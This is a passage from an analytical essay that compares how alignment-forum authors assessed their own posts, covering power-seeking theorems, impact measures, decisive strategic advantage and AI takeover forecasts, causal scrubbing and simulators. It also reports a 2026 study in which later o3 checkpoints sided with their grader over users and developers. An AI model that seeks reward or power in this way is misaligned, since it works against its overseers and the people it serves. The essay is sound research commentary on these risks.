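This is a change of wording or emphasis, since Hilton did not say that the figures were wrong. But the passage shows how an accurate figure can mislead. The count of seven leaves out the interpretability researchers, as the post says. Hilton confirms elsewhere in the post that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split, and that the head of that work co-founded Anthropic. Someone who read only the sentence about the seven could conclude that OpenAI lost little safety research in the split. Hilton later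 added a warning to the passage that this fact alone did not give a complete picture.

Hilton's opinion of OpenAI changed much more after the Review. They wrote a new retrospective in May 2024. In a March 2026 note, they said that the original self-review no longer reflected their views well, at least in tone, and warned that OpenAI and its leadership tend to make misleading statements. They still roughly endorsed the 2024 retrospective's assessment of how accurate the post had been in 2022, though with a somewhat more negative slant. Hilton thus distinguished between whether a claim was true when they made it and whether it is still true, which many self-reviews do not do.

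### "I was misread"

Authors often respond to criticism by saying that readers took the post the wrong way, and Hilton's remark about defensiveness is a mild example. The self-review of *Simulators* on *Reviews (All Years)* is blunter. Its author writes that the post mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it.

One can read this as an admission. A post is meant to get an idea across, and if many careful readers come away with a different one, the writing has partly failed. Some authors accept this, including TurnTrout, who wrote a new series of posts to fix the explanation in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Accepting responsibility in this way also lets readers who held the mistaken version drop it.

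But an author can also defend a claim with the same words, because they attribute the mistake to the reader's understanding. This defence is hard to challenge, since nobody knows better than the author what the author meant. Someone who made a strong claim and now believes a weaker one can say, perhaps quite sincerely, that they meant the weaker one all along, and so change the claim without admitting an error.

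In 2023 Matthew Barnett wrote a post on "value misspecification", the problem of giving an AI system an adequate description of human values. One reviewer thought Barnett's point was that researchers had changed their minds. In 2007, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had thought it impossible to extract such a description safely, but by 2023 language models such as GPT-4 could supply an approximate one. The reviewer complained that many early commenters had attacked Barnett for claims he had not made.

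The reviewer rejected a similar complaint from the other side, in a disclaimer Yudkowsky had added to an old essay about a wish-granting device, saying that readers had misunderstood its purpose. The reviewer found this implausible and suggested that people overestimate how accurately they remember what Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years ago.

The reviewer believed that readers had misread Barnett but not Yudkowsky, and in both cases relied on the text over anyone's memory of it. Checking the text is a reasonable test for self-reviews too. If the disputed claim isn't in the post, readers misread the author, who at most explained something badly. If the claim is there and the author now disowns it, the author is correcting the post without acknowledging it. The test works less well when a post suggests a claim without stating it, as with Hilton's seven researchers. The result also depends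 on who applies the test, since Yudkowsky's defenders had read the same essay and disagreed with the reviewer about what it said.

In the tally of self-reviews, an author's claim to have been misread counted as a change of wording at most. The tally probably misses a few substantive corrections, because finding them would mean comparing each of these self-reviews with the original post and the criticism.

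### Why some claims are easier to mark wrong

The table sorts the main claims from these self-reviews by what could have shown them to be false.

| Claim | What could show it false | Author's later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of at least 25% over EfficientZero, early in a window of six to 24 months | Scores on Atari 100k | Wrong |
| Research will shift to systems that learn many tasks | A review of the literature | Correct |
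| Reinforcement learning can improve greatly without major new ideas | No agreed test | Subjective, but still supported |
| Useful interpretability results may be too dangerous to publish | Such results making AI much more capable, or failing to | Wrong |
| People can do better without interpretability | A comparison of methods on realistic tasks | "Basically right", with a grade of "unsure" |
| 1% of resources is enough for AI welfare | No agreed test | 0.2% seems better |
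| The brain's salt detector is in the amygdala | Neuroscience research | Wrong |
| None of seven alignment researchers went to Anthropic | Staff records | Regrets the passage, not the figure |

The authors called a claim wrong only where outside evidence bore on it. A forecast is easy to grade when its author has said in advance what would count as failure. Numbers helped 1a3orn do this because the forecast combined a threshold, a benchmark and a deadline. There was nothing to check Greenblatt's percentage against, so Greenblatt could replace it without admitting a mistake.

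Authors also lose less by giving up a claim of this kind. 1a3orn's explanation of EfficientZero was just as useful after the 25% forecast failed, and Byrnes's theory did not need the amygdala. Giving up a conceptual thesis often leaves little of the post. Conceptual theses also tend to contain terms that the author can narrow in response to a counterexample, and qualifiers such as "almost every" allow for exceptions.

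Rohin Shah's 2018 post on coherence arguments is highly conceptual, and Shah still endorsed it a year later. Coherence arguments hold that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility will make choices that leave it worse off for no benefit. Many people concluded from them that advanced AI would pursue goals. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function.

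Let π be any rule that specifies an agent's action in each situation. Define a utility function u over complete histories h, so that u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π specifies, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets a utility of 1, the maximum, so it maximises expected utility even if π has it twitch at random intervals or do nothing for ever. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't by itself imply that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

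In the self-review, Shah called the main argument sound and important, and regretted that it was still needed because the community did not yet seem to believe it. The argument is abstract, but anyone can check it line by line, and it holds. This case therefore does not support the idea that authors rarely mark conceptual theses wrong because such theses can't be refuted.

Another reviewer accepted the post's proof but thought its title "arguably less true", because coherence arguments can include more than the formal theorems. For example, an agent that refuses to hand over endless money for nothing is at least somewhat goal-directed. Whether this is an objection to Shah depends on what counts as a coherence argument, which no proof or experiment can decide.

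Timing may also explain part of the pattern. Readers can check a proof the day it appears, so commenters have a good chance of finding a serious mistake long before the Review. A forecast for the following year can fail only later, often around the time the author writes a self-review. Errors in proofs sometimes last until then too. TurnTrout's work on power-seeking was also mathematical, and TurnTrout conceded only in the self-review, a year later, that the original claim was too general.

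## Self-reviews that withdrew or rebuilt the main argument

None of the 54 self-reviews in the count withdrew a central claim or the main argument for it. Outside the count, in January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up the main argument of one of his posts from 2019 and advised against including it among that year's best. Alex Turner kept the main ideas of two posts but rebuilt the arguments for them. Buck Shlegeris's team stopped a line of research because of results from a method meant to help it, but he stood by the method.

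### Kokotajlo on technological leads

In a "soft takeoff", AI transforms the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. A "decisive strategic advantage", or DSA, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one group to take over the world, whether or not it tries. Many people thought a DSA required a sudden jump in which one project's AI left everyone else behind, and they considered such a jump unlikely. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued against this view using an analogy to history.

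He laid out an improved version of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, before explaining what was wrong with it:

1. The question is how likely a DSA is if there is a soft takeoff.
2. In a soft takeoff, a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a DSA.
3. So a soft takeoff could produce a DSA if some project begins with such a lead and keeps it for a few years.
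4. Leads of this length are fairly common today, and there could well be one in AI research.
5. There is a reasonable chance that the leader would keep its lead.
6. So there is a reasonable chance of a DSA.

The range in step 2 comes from the analogy. For much of history a 30-year lead was probably too short for world domination, but from the Industrial Revolution onwards it was probably long enough. If the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it falls from 30 years to 3 years at ten times the pace and to 0.3 years at a hundred times.

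For step 5, Kokotajlo had weighed the forces that shorten a lead, such as spying and leaks, against those that lengthen it. A leader can keep its discoveries secret, attract talent and investment, and lobby for rules that hold back competitors. He thought spying had mattered more in the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. In a soft takeoff they might have only months or a few years to steal them from a single company.

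He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. The others need three years to catch up. If the world's output rises to 1,000 ideas a year and the leader's lead is still 300, the others need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

This would be no obstacle if every project relied on its own secret discoveries. Kokotajlo compares that case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposes that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help its rivals just as much. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars, so that the leader gains a little distance but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.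 Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

One commenter asked whether a DSA should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that a better model was probably possible. But if the required lead shrinks as step 2 supposes, measuring it in ideas doesn't fix the argument. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at 1,000 a year. A leader that starts 300 ideas ahead has to increase its lead tenfold in either case.

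A stronger objection was that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as technology, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader. He thought a DSA was probably more likely this time than in the past, but couldn't say whether the effect was large enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

Commenters on the original post had often criticized step 5, but Kokotajlo believed none of them had noticed this flaw. He found it a few months after publication, well before the Review, while writing an improved version of the post. He had promised that version partly because of feedback from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

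A commenter thought the post should stay in the running because the flaw did not refute its thesis and an edit could fix it. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a DSA. But he thought the corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion", since it makes a DSA unlikely when many projects share the progress. A corrected post would have been completely different, and much like his review.

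He therefore withdrew the argument but kept the claim in the title. He still accepted steps 2 and 4, and thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. Such a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, so it wouldn't have to defeat one in war. Kokotajlo also admitted he was confused, because his model suggested that leads should shrink, but history seemed to him full of rapid takeovers.

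Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, the post tied for 86th out of 115. These voters may have been following Kokotajlo's advice, but their votes don't show why they voted as they did, and several AI posts whose authors had given no such advice finished lower.

### Turner on limiting an AI's impact

Turner's 2018 post on impact measures addressed the risk that an AI system will pursue a badly specified goal to extremes. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world too much. Earlier researchers had tried to list the changes that matter, and Turner proposed looking at the agent's abilities instead. Before each action, the agent would estimate how well it could achieve many different goals if it took the action and if it did nothing. The penalty would depend on the difference, whether the action raised or lowered its abilities.

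Suppose there are only three goals, and an idle agent could achieve them to degrees of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making a paperclip uses a little energy and lowers each figure by 0.01, so the penalty is 0.03. Seizing control of a laboratory raises all three to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2, or 40 times as much. Turner's actual proposal covered every goal that a computer program could express, and set the agent's allowance in multiples of the impact of an action such as making one paperclip.

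One commenter doubted that a penalty could block every catastrophic plan, make no assumptions about human values and still let the agent do anything useful. Another liked the treatment of power-seeking but feared that penalising gains in ability would make the agent settle for worse solutions than safety required. A third found the proof of one theorem unclear because it relied on an undefined term, and suggested a simpler proof.

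In the self-review, Turner restated the argument that an agent whose goal isn't actively malicious has reason to harm people only if doing so makes it better able to achieve that goal. A designer could therefore penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, without having to describe human values.

This restatement differs in substance from the original, although Turner presented it as a clearer account of the same idea. The 2018 penalty covered both gains and losses of ability, and for many goals besides the agent's own. The restatement mentions only gains, and only for the agent's own goal. In the example, making the paperclip lowers every ability, so it would be penalized slightly under the original rule and not at all under a rule that counts only gains. This self-review was counted as a change of wording, but the main argument had changed from protecting the agent's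 environment in general to preventing the pursuit of power.

The post is not in Pace's list of the highest-ranked AI posts in the 2018 round, which had 20 AI posts on the ballot. *Reframing Impact*, the series Turner wrote to explain the idea properly, tied for 25th of 115 the following year. The results come from different ballots, so they are only weak evidence that the new explanation was better.

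Turner later wrote of being "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, despite seeing some reasons to think they could work. Turner now valued the work more for what it had taught researchers about power.

### Turner on why AI systems might seek power

Researchers had long suspected that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Turner's 2019 post on power-seeking tried to prove a version of this. It defined an agent's power in a given situation as how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. An optimal agent always chooses the best action for its goal.

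In one of Turner's examples, an agent plays a small game. It can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it must then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Choosing any of the three ends the game. Each situation has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the reward of its final situation forever.

An agent that cares only about the distant future will aim for the best of the three endings. Each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of the possible reward functions. Waiting also gives the agent more power. The expected value of the largest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1), so the agent can expect 2/3 if it still has two endings to choose from, but only 1/2 once it has taken the candy. If the agent cares only about its next reward, waiting is as likely to be optimal as taking the candy.

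The post originally claimed, without restriction, that optimal agents tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results behind this claim. Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation. For a while it remained possible that some other result would prove the general claim.

In the self-review a year later, Turner showed that none could, because the claim is false. In the counterexample, the agent chooses between two routes. One leads straight to a dead end with reward R₂. The other passes through two situations with rewards R₃ and R₄, and then offers a choice between final rewards R₅ and R₆. The longer route leaves the agent more options, so it offers more power under any sensible definition.

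All the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a given reward is at most x is x². High rewards are therefore more common than low ones. If γ is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before, the average value of the longer route is

Y = (1 − γ)R₃ + γ(1 − γ)R₄ + γ² max(R₅, R₆).

The dead end beats a route worth y with probability 1 − y², so its chance of being optimal is 1 − E[Y²], where E means the expected value. For γ = 0.12 this is about 51%. The route with less power is therefore optimal for a slight majority of reward functions, which refutes the general claim. This happens because the rewards are skewed, with half of them above 0.71 but a mean of only 0.67. The longer route averages several rewards, which usually brings its value closer to the mean, so the dead end's single reward beats it slightly more often than not.

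Turner gave the probability as about 91%, which is inconsistent with the formula, so one of them is wrong. The expected value of Y is at least 2/3, so E[Y²] is at least 4/9, and the dead end's chance of being optimal is at most 5/9, or about 56%, for any γ. The counterexample would still work if the probability were 51%.

Turner had spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and rewriting the accompanying paper, and he completely rewrote the post for the Review. The new version replaced the general claim with conditions under which power-seeking is more likely to be optimal. It also changed the established term "instrumental convergence" to "robust instrumentality", after the researcher Andrew Critch asked what was supposed to be converging. The new term did not catch on, and Turner later switched back to the old one.

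In a review from the same round, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called the post excellent and thought its definition of power was basically correct, but saw two central problems. The theorems didn't explain which features of an environment make power useful, and Turner's mathematical model was poorly suited to finding out. The model treats the whole world as a single state, with no separate parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them.

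Wentworth illustrated what was missing with a strategy game. Players can build, move and destroy many things, but over a long game most of these matter only through their effect on a few resource counts. Anyone who wants to influence the distant future therefore has to compete for the same few resources. Turner agreed with the criticism and argued that both kinds of theory would be useful. Unlike Kosoy and Shah, who had found an error in what Turner claimed for the theorems, Wentworth had found a limit to what the theorems could explain.

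Another commenter pointed out that the same mathematics could be reassuring, since optimal agents that tend to keep their options open might avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied with the example of a branching tree. At each fork, most goals favour the branch with more endings, but every agent eventually reaches one ending and has no options left. An agent can therefore keep its options open for a while and still do something irreversible later.

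The rewritten post tied for 18th of 115 among voters with at least 1,000 karma. The theorems then appeared in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a paper at a leading machine learning conference. The paper proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal agents tend to seek power. In the candy game, for example, swapping candy with the chocolate bar turns any goal that favours candy into one that favours waiting. Shah and Critch, whose criticisms had led to changes in the post, were among the paper's co-authors.

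The repair left a larger problem, which is that real AI systems are not optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to systems that learn imperfectly or choose partly at random. In the May 2023 note calling the 2019 post irrelevant to alignment in practice, Turner also objects to how the post treats reward. The theorems assume an agent that tries to maximise its reward, but Turner had since argued that reward is a signal that shapes a system during training and need not be what the trained system wants. Turner warns that the post could damage readers' intuitions about alignment unless they already understand this distinction.

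Turner added conditions to the theorem in his self-review. In the later note, he went further and rejected the assumptions that had connected it to real AI systems, though neither revision made the narrower theorems false.

### Shlegeris on testing explanations of neural networks

Causal scrubbing is a way to test an explanation of how a neural network produces its output. Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2022. For example, the explanation might be that a certain part of a language model only registers whether a sentence mentions a city. When the model reads a sentence that mentions one, researchers should then be able to replace that part's activity with its activity on any other such sentence without making the model perform worse. If the model performs much worse, the part was carrying information that the explanation left out.

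The researchers can then score the explanation by how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose the model's average prediction error is 2.0 normally and 4.0 when they replace its activity at random. If the error is 3.0 when they make only the replacements that the explanation allows, the explanation accounts for (4.0 − 3.0)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 50%, of the performance.

In the opening of his self-review, shown on *Reviews (All Years)*, Shlegeris calls this by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He says the work's core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability", and that those results led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

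As far as the post is concerned, this was a successful experiment rather than an admission of error. Shlegeris and colleagues had proposed a test, and it worked as intended if it exposed weak explanations. They had hoped researchers would find explanations good enough to pass, but that didn't happen. Dropping a line of work after a few months of poor results also saves time.

But the value of the negative results depends on whether the test was fair. An explanation may score badly because it is wrong, because it is roughly right but leaves out many small effects, or because the network has no mechanism simple enough for people to describe. A researcher who only needs a rough explanation, perhaps to detect one dangerous behaviour, could accept a low score and carry on. Shlegeris's confidence in the measure is therefore an important part of the case for stopping. If the test demanded more than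 safety work needs, abandoning the research would have been a mistake.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would put less effort into complete explanations. This supports Shlegeris's pessimism about such explanations. It is weaker support for giving up interpretability altogether, because the team kept its partial methods.

### What made the problems visible

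Kokotajlo and Turner each showed that something could happen under favourable conditions, but left a condition out of the original post and treated the result as likely in general. In Kokotajlo's argument, a leader can keep its advantage as progress accelerates if most of its progress comes from its own secret discoveries. In Turner's theorem, optimal agents tend to seek power if the environment has the right symmetries.

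Kokotajlo and Turner had also stated their arguments precisely enough for someone to find the gap. When Kokotajlo distinguished ideas from years, he got a different answer from his own toy model. Turner could construct a game in which the general claim failed. Shlegeris and colleagues had gone further and designed a test that their explanations could fail.

All three authors also still had something useful after the reassessment. Kokotajlo had a better model of technological leads, Turner had narrower theorems and a new account of impact, and Shlegeris had a measure he trusted. An author whose post consisted only of the failed argument would have had less to replace it with.

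## Authors' verdicts compared with other people's

Turner learned from Kosoy and Shah that he had misinterpreted one of his results, while Kokotajlo found a flaw that he thought all his commenters had missed. Comparing an author's verdict with other people's can reveal errors the author overlooked and errors the author was the first to concede. It can't show who is right when the verdicts differ, because reviewers make mistakes too. They also often prefer a rival theory, and some work with the author.

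The four posts compared here are all well known, which is why so many people wrote about them. Readers can settle many of the disagreements about Kokotajlo's forecast of the years to 2026 by comparing it with events. For the other three posts, the best check is usually what the author wrote.

### *Simulators*

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer who posts as janus published *Simulators*, about what kind of thing a language model is. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is not an agent, a genie or an oracle, the three designs for advanced AI that earlier theorists had mostly discussed. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, explains the three using global warming. An agent given the goal of stopping it would pursue that goal without further instructions. A genie would carry out one order, such as sending the coal industry an angry letter, and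 wait for the next. An oracle would only answer questions.

GPT reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text so far is x₁, …, xₜ, each step draws

xₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | x₁, …, xₜ).

janus compares the rule P to the laws of physics and the text to the state of the world. The rule is the "simulator", and the characters and events in the text are "simulacra". The laws of physics have no stake in what any animal wants, and a model can likewise write both a detective and a murderer without having the goals of either. janus concluded that a model trained to predict text could simulate agents with any goals, and that only the model's own power limits how capable those agents can be.

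In the self-review, janus called the post obvious and widely misread. They said they would write it differently now but still endorsed everything they remembered writing. They thought its main value was giving people words for things they had noticed but struggled to express.

Oliver Habryka reviewed the same post and judged its core thesis wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next, and doubted that GPT works this way. One of his examples, borrowed from Yudkowsky, involves a hash function, which turns a text into a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page shows the code first and the text after it. The writer began with the text, but a model that has read only the code must reverse it to predict the text, so imitating the writer's steps won't help.

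Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models probably don't run a simulation internally and suggested that janus could have chosen a better word. He still thought janus had described the most surprising recent development in AI, that a system could copy intelligence from data. Another commenter said the correct reading of "GPT is a simulator" is that the simulation is the text as it grows, and that it is a mistake to think the network contains a model of the physical Earth and moves it forward in time.

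janus's text mostly supports Davis. Habryka had seen people infer from the post that language models could never outperform humans, because they only simulate humans. But janus had set the limit at the model's power, not at human ability, so these readers drew a conclusion that the post contradicts.

The text also gives Habryka some support. janus listed nine reasons for preferring the word "simulator", the last being that to do anything "the model must act through simulation of something". A commenter who found seven of the nine basically correct called this one "either false or vacuous". The self-review doesn't mention it, so janus missed an error if the claim is false. Even if it is vacuous, it still invites the stronger reading that Habryka rejected.

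Other reviewers disagreed more about whether the post mattered than about whether it was true. One also found it obvious at first, but came to value having a single name for a mistake that had needed a separate argument each time. Another found it uninteresting but credited janus with pointing out how poorly the earlier theories of agents and oracles fit language models. Voters ranked it 15th among the posts of 2022. janus was more modest, writing that they would have failed abysmally if *Simulators* turned out to be their most significant contribution.

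### *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*

Rohin Shah's post has a narrower thesis, that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself give an AI system goals in the ordinary sense. Shah still endorsed it a year later.

None of the main critics disputed Shah's proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Daniel Filan, who called the title "arguably less true", valued the post because it limits which arguments people can validly give for worrying about goal-directed AI. Shah strongly agreed with Filan's review and quoted this point in the self-review. Shah also said that Filan wrote the review without his input, although both worked at the same research centre. That connection makes their agreement weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

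Vanessa Kosoy had mixed feelings about the post. Kosoy accepted that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought Shah had misunderstood Yudkowsky, whose writing was a main target of the post. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent has goals, then expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah's proof doesn't contradict that claim, because it concerns whether the agent has goals in the first place.

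Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, objected to the conclusion people might draw from the proof. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence arguments can push a system towards having goals but don't guarantee that it will have them. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and $3 less. If it cares about money and notices the loss, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

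AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes a middle position. It accepts that advanced AI needn't be coherent or goal-directed, but finds some pressure towards greater coherence and, in a system that already has weak goals, arguably towards stronger ones. This is compatible with Shah's proof, which shows only that coherence is not enough to make a system goal-directed and doesn't cover how a system might change once it notices that it is losing something.

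Shah came close to conceding that the title was too broad. In a discussion with a commenter, he agreed that expected utility theory does restrict a system's behaviour if one specifies what the system would do in every possible situation, including those it never meets. He thought this might affect the title but not the main lesson, that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk "by themselves". The title lacks that qualification, which would have answered much of the criticism.

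One researcher among the critics examined the dispute and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though the issue was more complex than he had made it seem. The researcher then found several problems in how their own post framed the arguments and edited it heavily.

### *Reward is not the optimization target*

In a 2022 post, Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning would come to want reward. He argued that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes the system. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations may be about rubbish and bins, and need not involve the reward.

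A simple training rule shows why this is possible. Let θ be the network's adjustable numbers and π(a|s) the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. After the action earns a reward R, the rule is

θ ← θ + αR∇ log π(a|s),

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. A reward of 1 makes the action more likely next time, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward affects how far the network's numbers move, but the network need never receive it as an input or form any idea of it.

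The title's claim can't be true of every system that learns from rewards. EfficientZero, the Atari-playing system that 1a3orn explained, is designed to plan its moves partly by predicting the rewards they will bring, so reward is a target of its planning.

In the self-review, Turner rates the post highly and changes only its wording or emphasis. Voters also rated it highly, placing it fifth among posts from 2022. But they were judging importance, and a post can rank highly for correcting a common confusion even if its title overstates its claim.

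The later evidence is more directly relevant to the thesis. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

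This result counts against the strong claim that training doesn't lead models to seek reward. A model that can work out what its grader will score highly has a strategy that succeeds on many different tasks, and the training rule strengthens any strategy that succeeds. The result is still consistent with the weaker claim that reward *need not* become a system's goal. Siding with a grader is also not quite the same as seeking reward for its own sake, since a model might have learned a habit of following the grader's instructions.

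Turner's title states the strong claim, but he makes the weaker one in his later note on power-seeking. Neither he nor the voters could have used the o3 experiment, which came more than two years after the round ended. Their high estimates may have been reasonable at the time, but they are now poor evidence that the title is right.

### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a detailed story about the future of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and did the same for each later year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce their own equally detailed forecast from 2021 that had turned out more accurate.

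In the story, companies build huge models that handle images as well as text, and people pay to talk to chatbots. Excitement peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, when progress disappoints. Governments and political campaigns use AI for propaganda and censorship, which eventually divides the internet into separate ideological territories. Developers make models more useful by having them write notes to themselves and by combining them into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". In 2025 such a system plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. The same technology makes AI assistants useful in 2026.

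Kokotajlo reviewed the post soon after ChatGPT's release and still thought it was "great". He noted that AI had mastered Diplomacy sooner than he expected, though with a less general method. He was slightly less worried about propaganda, though he wasn't sure why, and linked to someone else's critique of that part. A month earlier he had felt uneasy about giving chatbots such a large role in the post, but the response to ChatGPT reassured him.

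Most of the self-review is about how the story would have continued. Kokotajlo had drafted a chapter in which AI takes over in 2027, and he expected a singularity (runaway technological change) between 2027 and 2029. He was correcting his readers here rather than the forecast, because he suspected that many who thought powerful AI was at least 20 years away had found the published story plausible without noticing how soon it implied a takeover.

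Apart from the one about Diplomacy, most of the predictions that people could judge by then were for 2022. A reader suggested that these had gone slightly too far, since the story had called GPT-3 obsolete and it wasn't really. Kokotajlo replied that there was almost no reason left to use the original GPT-3, but admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use. He hadn't mentioned this in the self-review.

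Much of the other criticism below the self-review was about whether machines could take Mercury apart fast enough to surround the Sun with solar collectors within a few years. One reader objected that focused sunlight can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface. This is true of mirrors, but the plan could use solar panels to power lasers, which avoids the limit by wasting most of the energy as heat. The reader also pointed out that the equipment on Mercury would melt, and Kokotajlo accepted this as a serious problem. None of this criticism affected any prediction for the years up to 2026.

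### How outside graders scored the forecast

In February 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Spicer gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

| Spicer's verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
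| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column corrects an arithmetic error. Spicer's totals for the ambiguous and wrong predictions were 8 and 6, which don't match the yearly figures. A reader noticed this but wrongly concluded there were 37 predictions. The yearly figures also give an average score of (19 × 2 + 9)/35, or 1.34, slightly below the 1.43 that Spicer reports.

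Of the predictions, 54% were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Forecasts are usually less accurate for later years, and the decline is steeper here because each year of the story builds on the one before.

Spicer also rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to support it. Multiplying this by the correctness score gives a maximum of 10 per prediction, and the forecast averaged 3.37. In an earlier study that used the same scale, Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 2.50. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so Spicer considered the comparison unfair.

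These scores are rough, since Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions are vague, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, but count as much as a specific figure. Difficulty is especially hard to judge afterwards. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the story about right when it appeared, so some of what surprised outsiders may have been close to expert opinion.

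Scott Alexander was even more impressed, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat humans at Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he was introducing a new forecast he had written with Kokotajlo. But he may have been too harsh in listing the first exception, since the story describes export controls as part of a chip battle under way in 2024 and doesn't say when they began.

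The most detailed later grading comes from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, for which Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and went through the story with him. The table combines the judgments from that interview with those in the self-review.

| Prediction and its date in the story | Self-review, soon after ChatGPT | Outside graders, 2025–26 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
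| Revenue covers training costs within about a year (2023) | Not mentioned | Among the best predictions | OpenAI's revenue reached $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, while training a model cost upwards of $100 million |
| Companies train nothing substantially bigger (2024) | Not mentioned | Among the best in 2025, a miss in 2026 | Companies trained some bigger models but also moved towards efficiency |
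| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (2024) | Not mentioned | Among the best predictions | Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Chatbots "basically on trend" | Among the worst predictions | More than a billion people used AI by 2026 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Not mentioned | Among the worst predictions | The shortage got worse |
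| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet (2024–26) | Slightly less worried, but too early to tell | Wrong | No such division, though the effect of propaganda is uncertain |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Happened early | Happened early | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022 against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Training on games produces useful agents (2025–26) | Diplomacy method less general than expected | Partly right | Agents arrived, but through training on mathematics, coding and web research |
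| AI assistants become useful (2026) | Not mentioned | Right | Assistants became widely available |

The self-review and Spicer's grading hardly overlap. Six of the seven predictions Spicer marked wrong were for 2023 or 2024, which were still in the future when Kokotajlo wrote the self-review. Kokotajlo conceded one miss, for 2025, a year Spicer didn't grade. Most of the difference between the two verdicts is therefore due to timing, so it is weak evidence about how candid Kokotajlo was.

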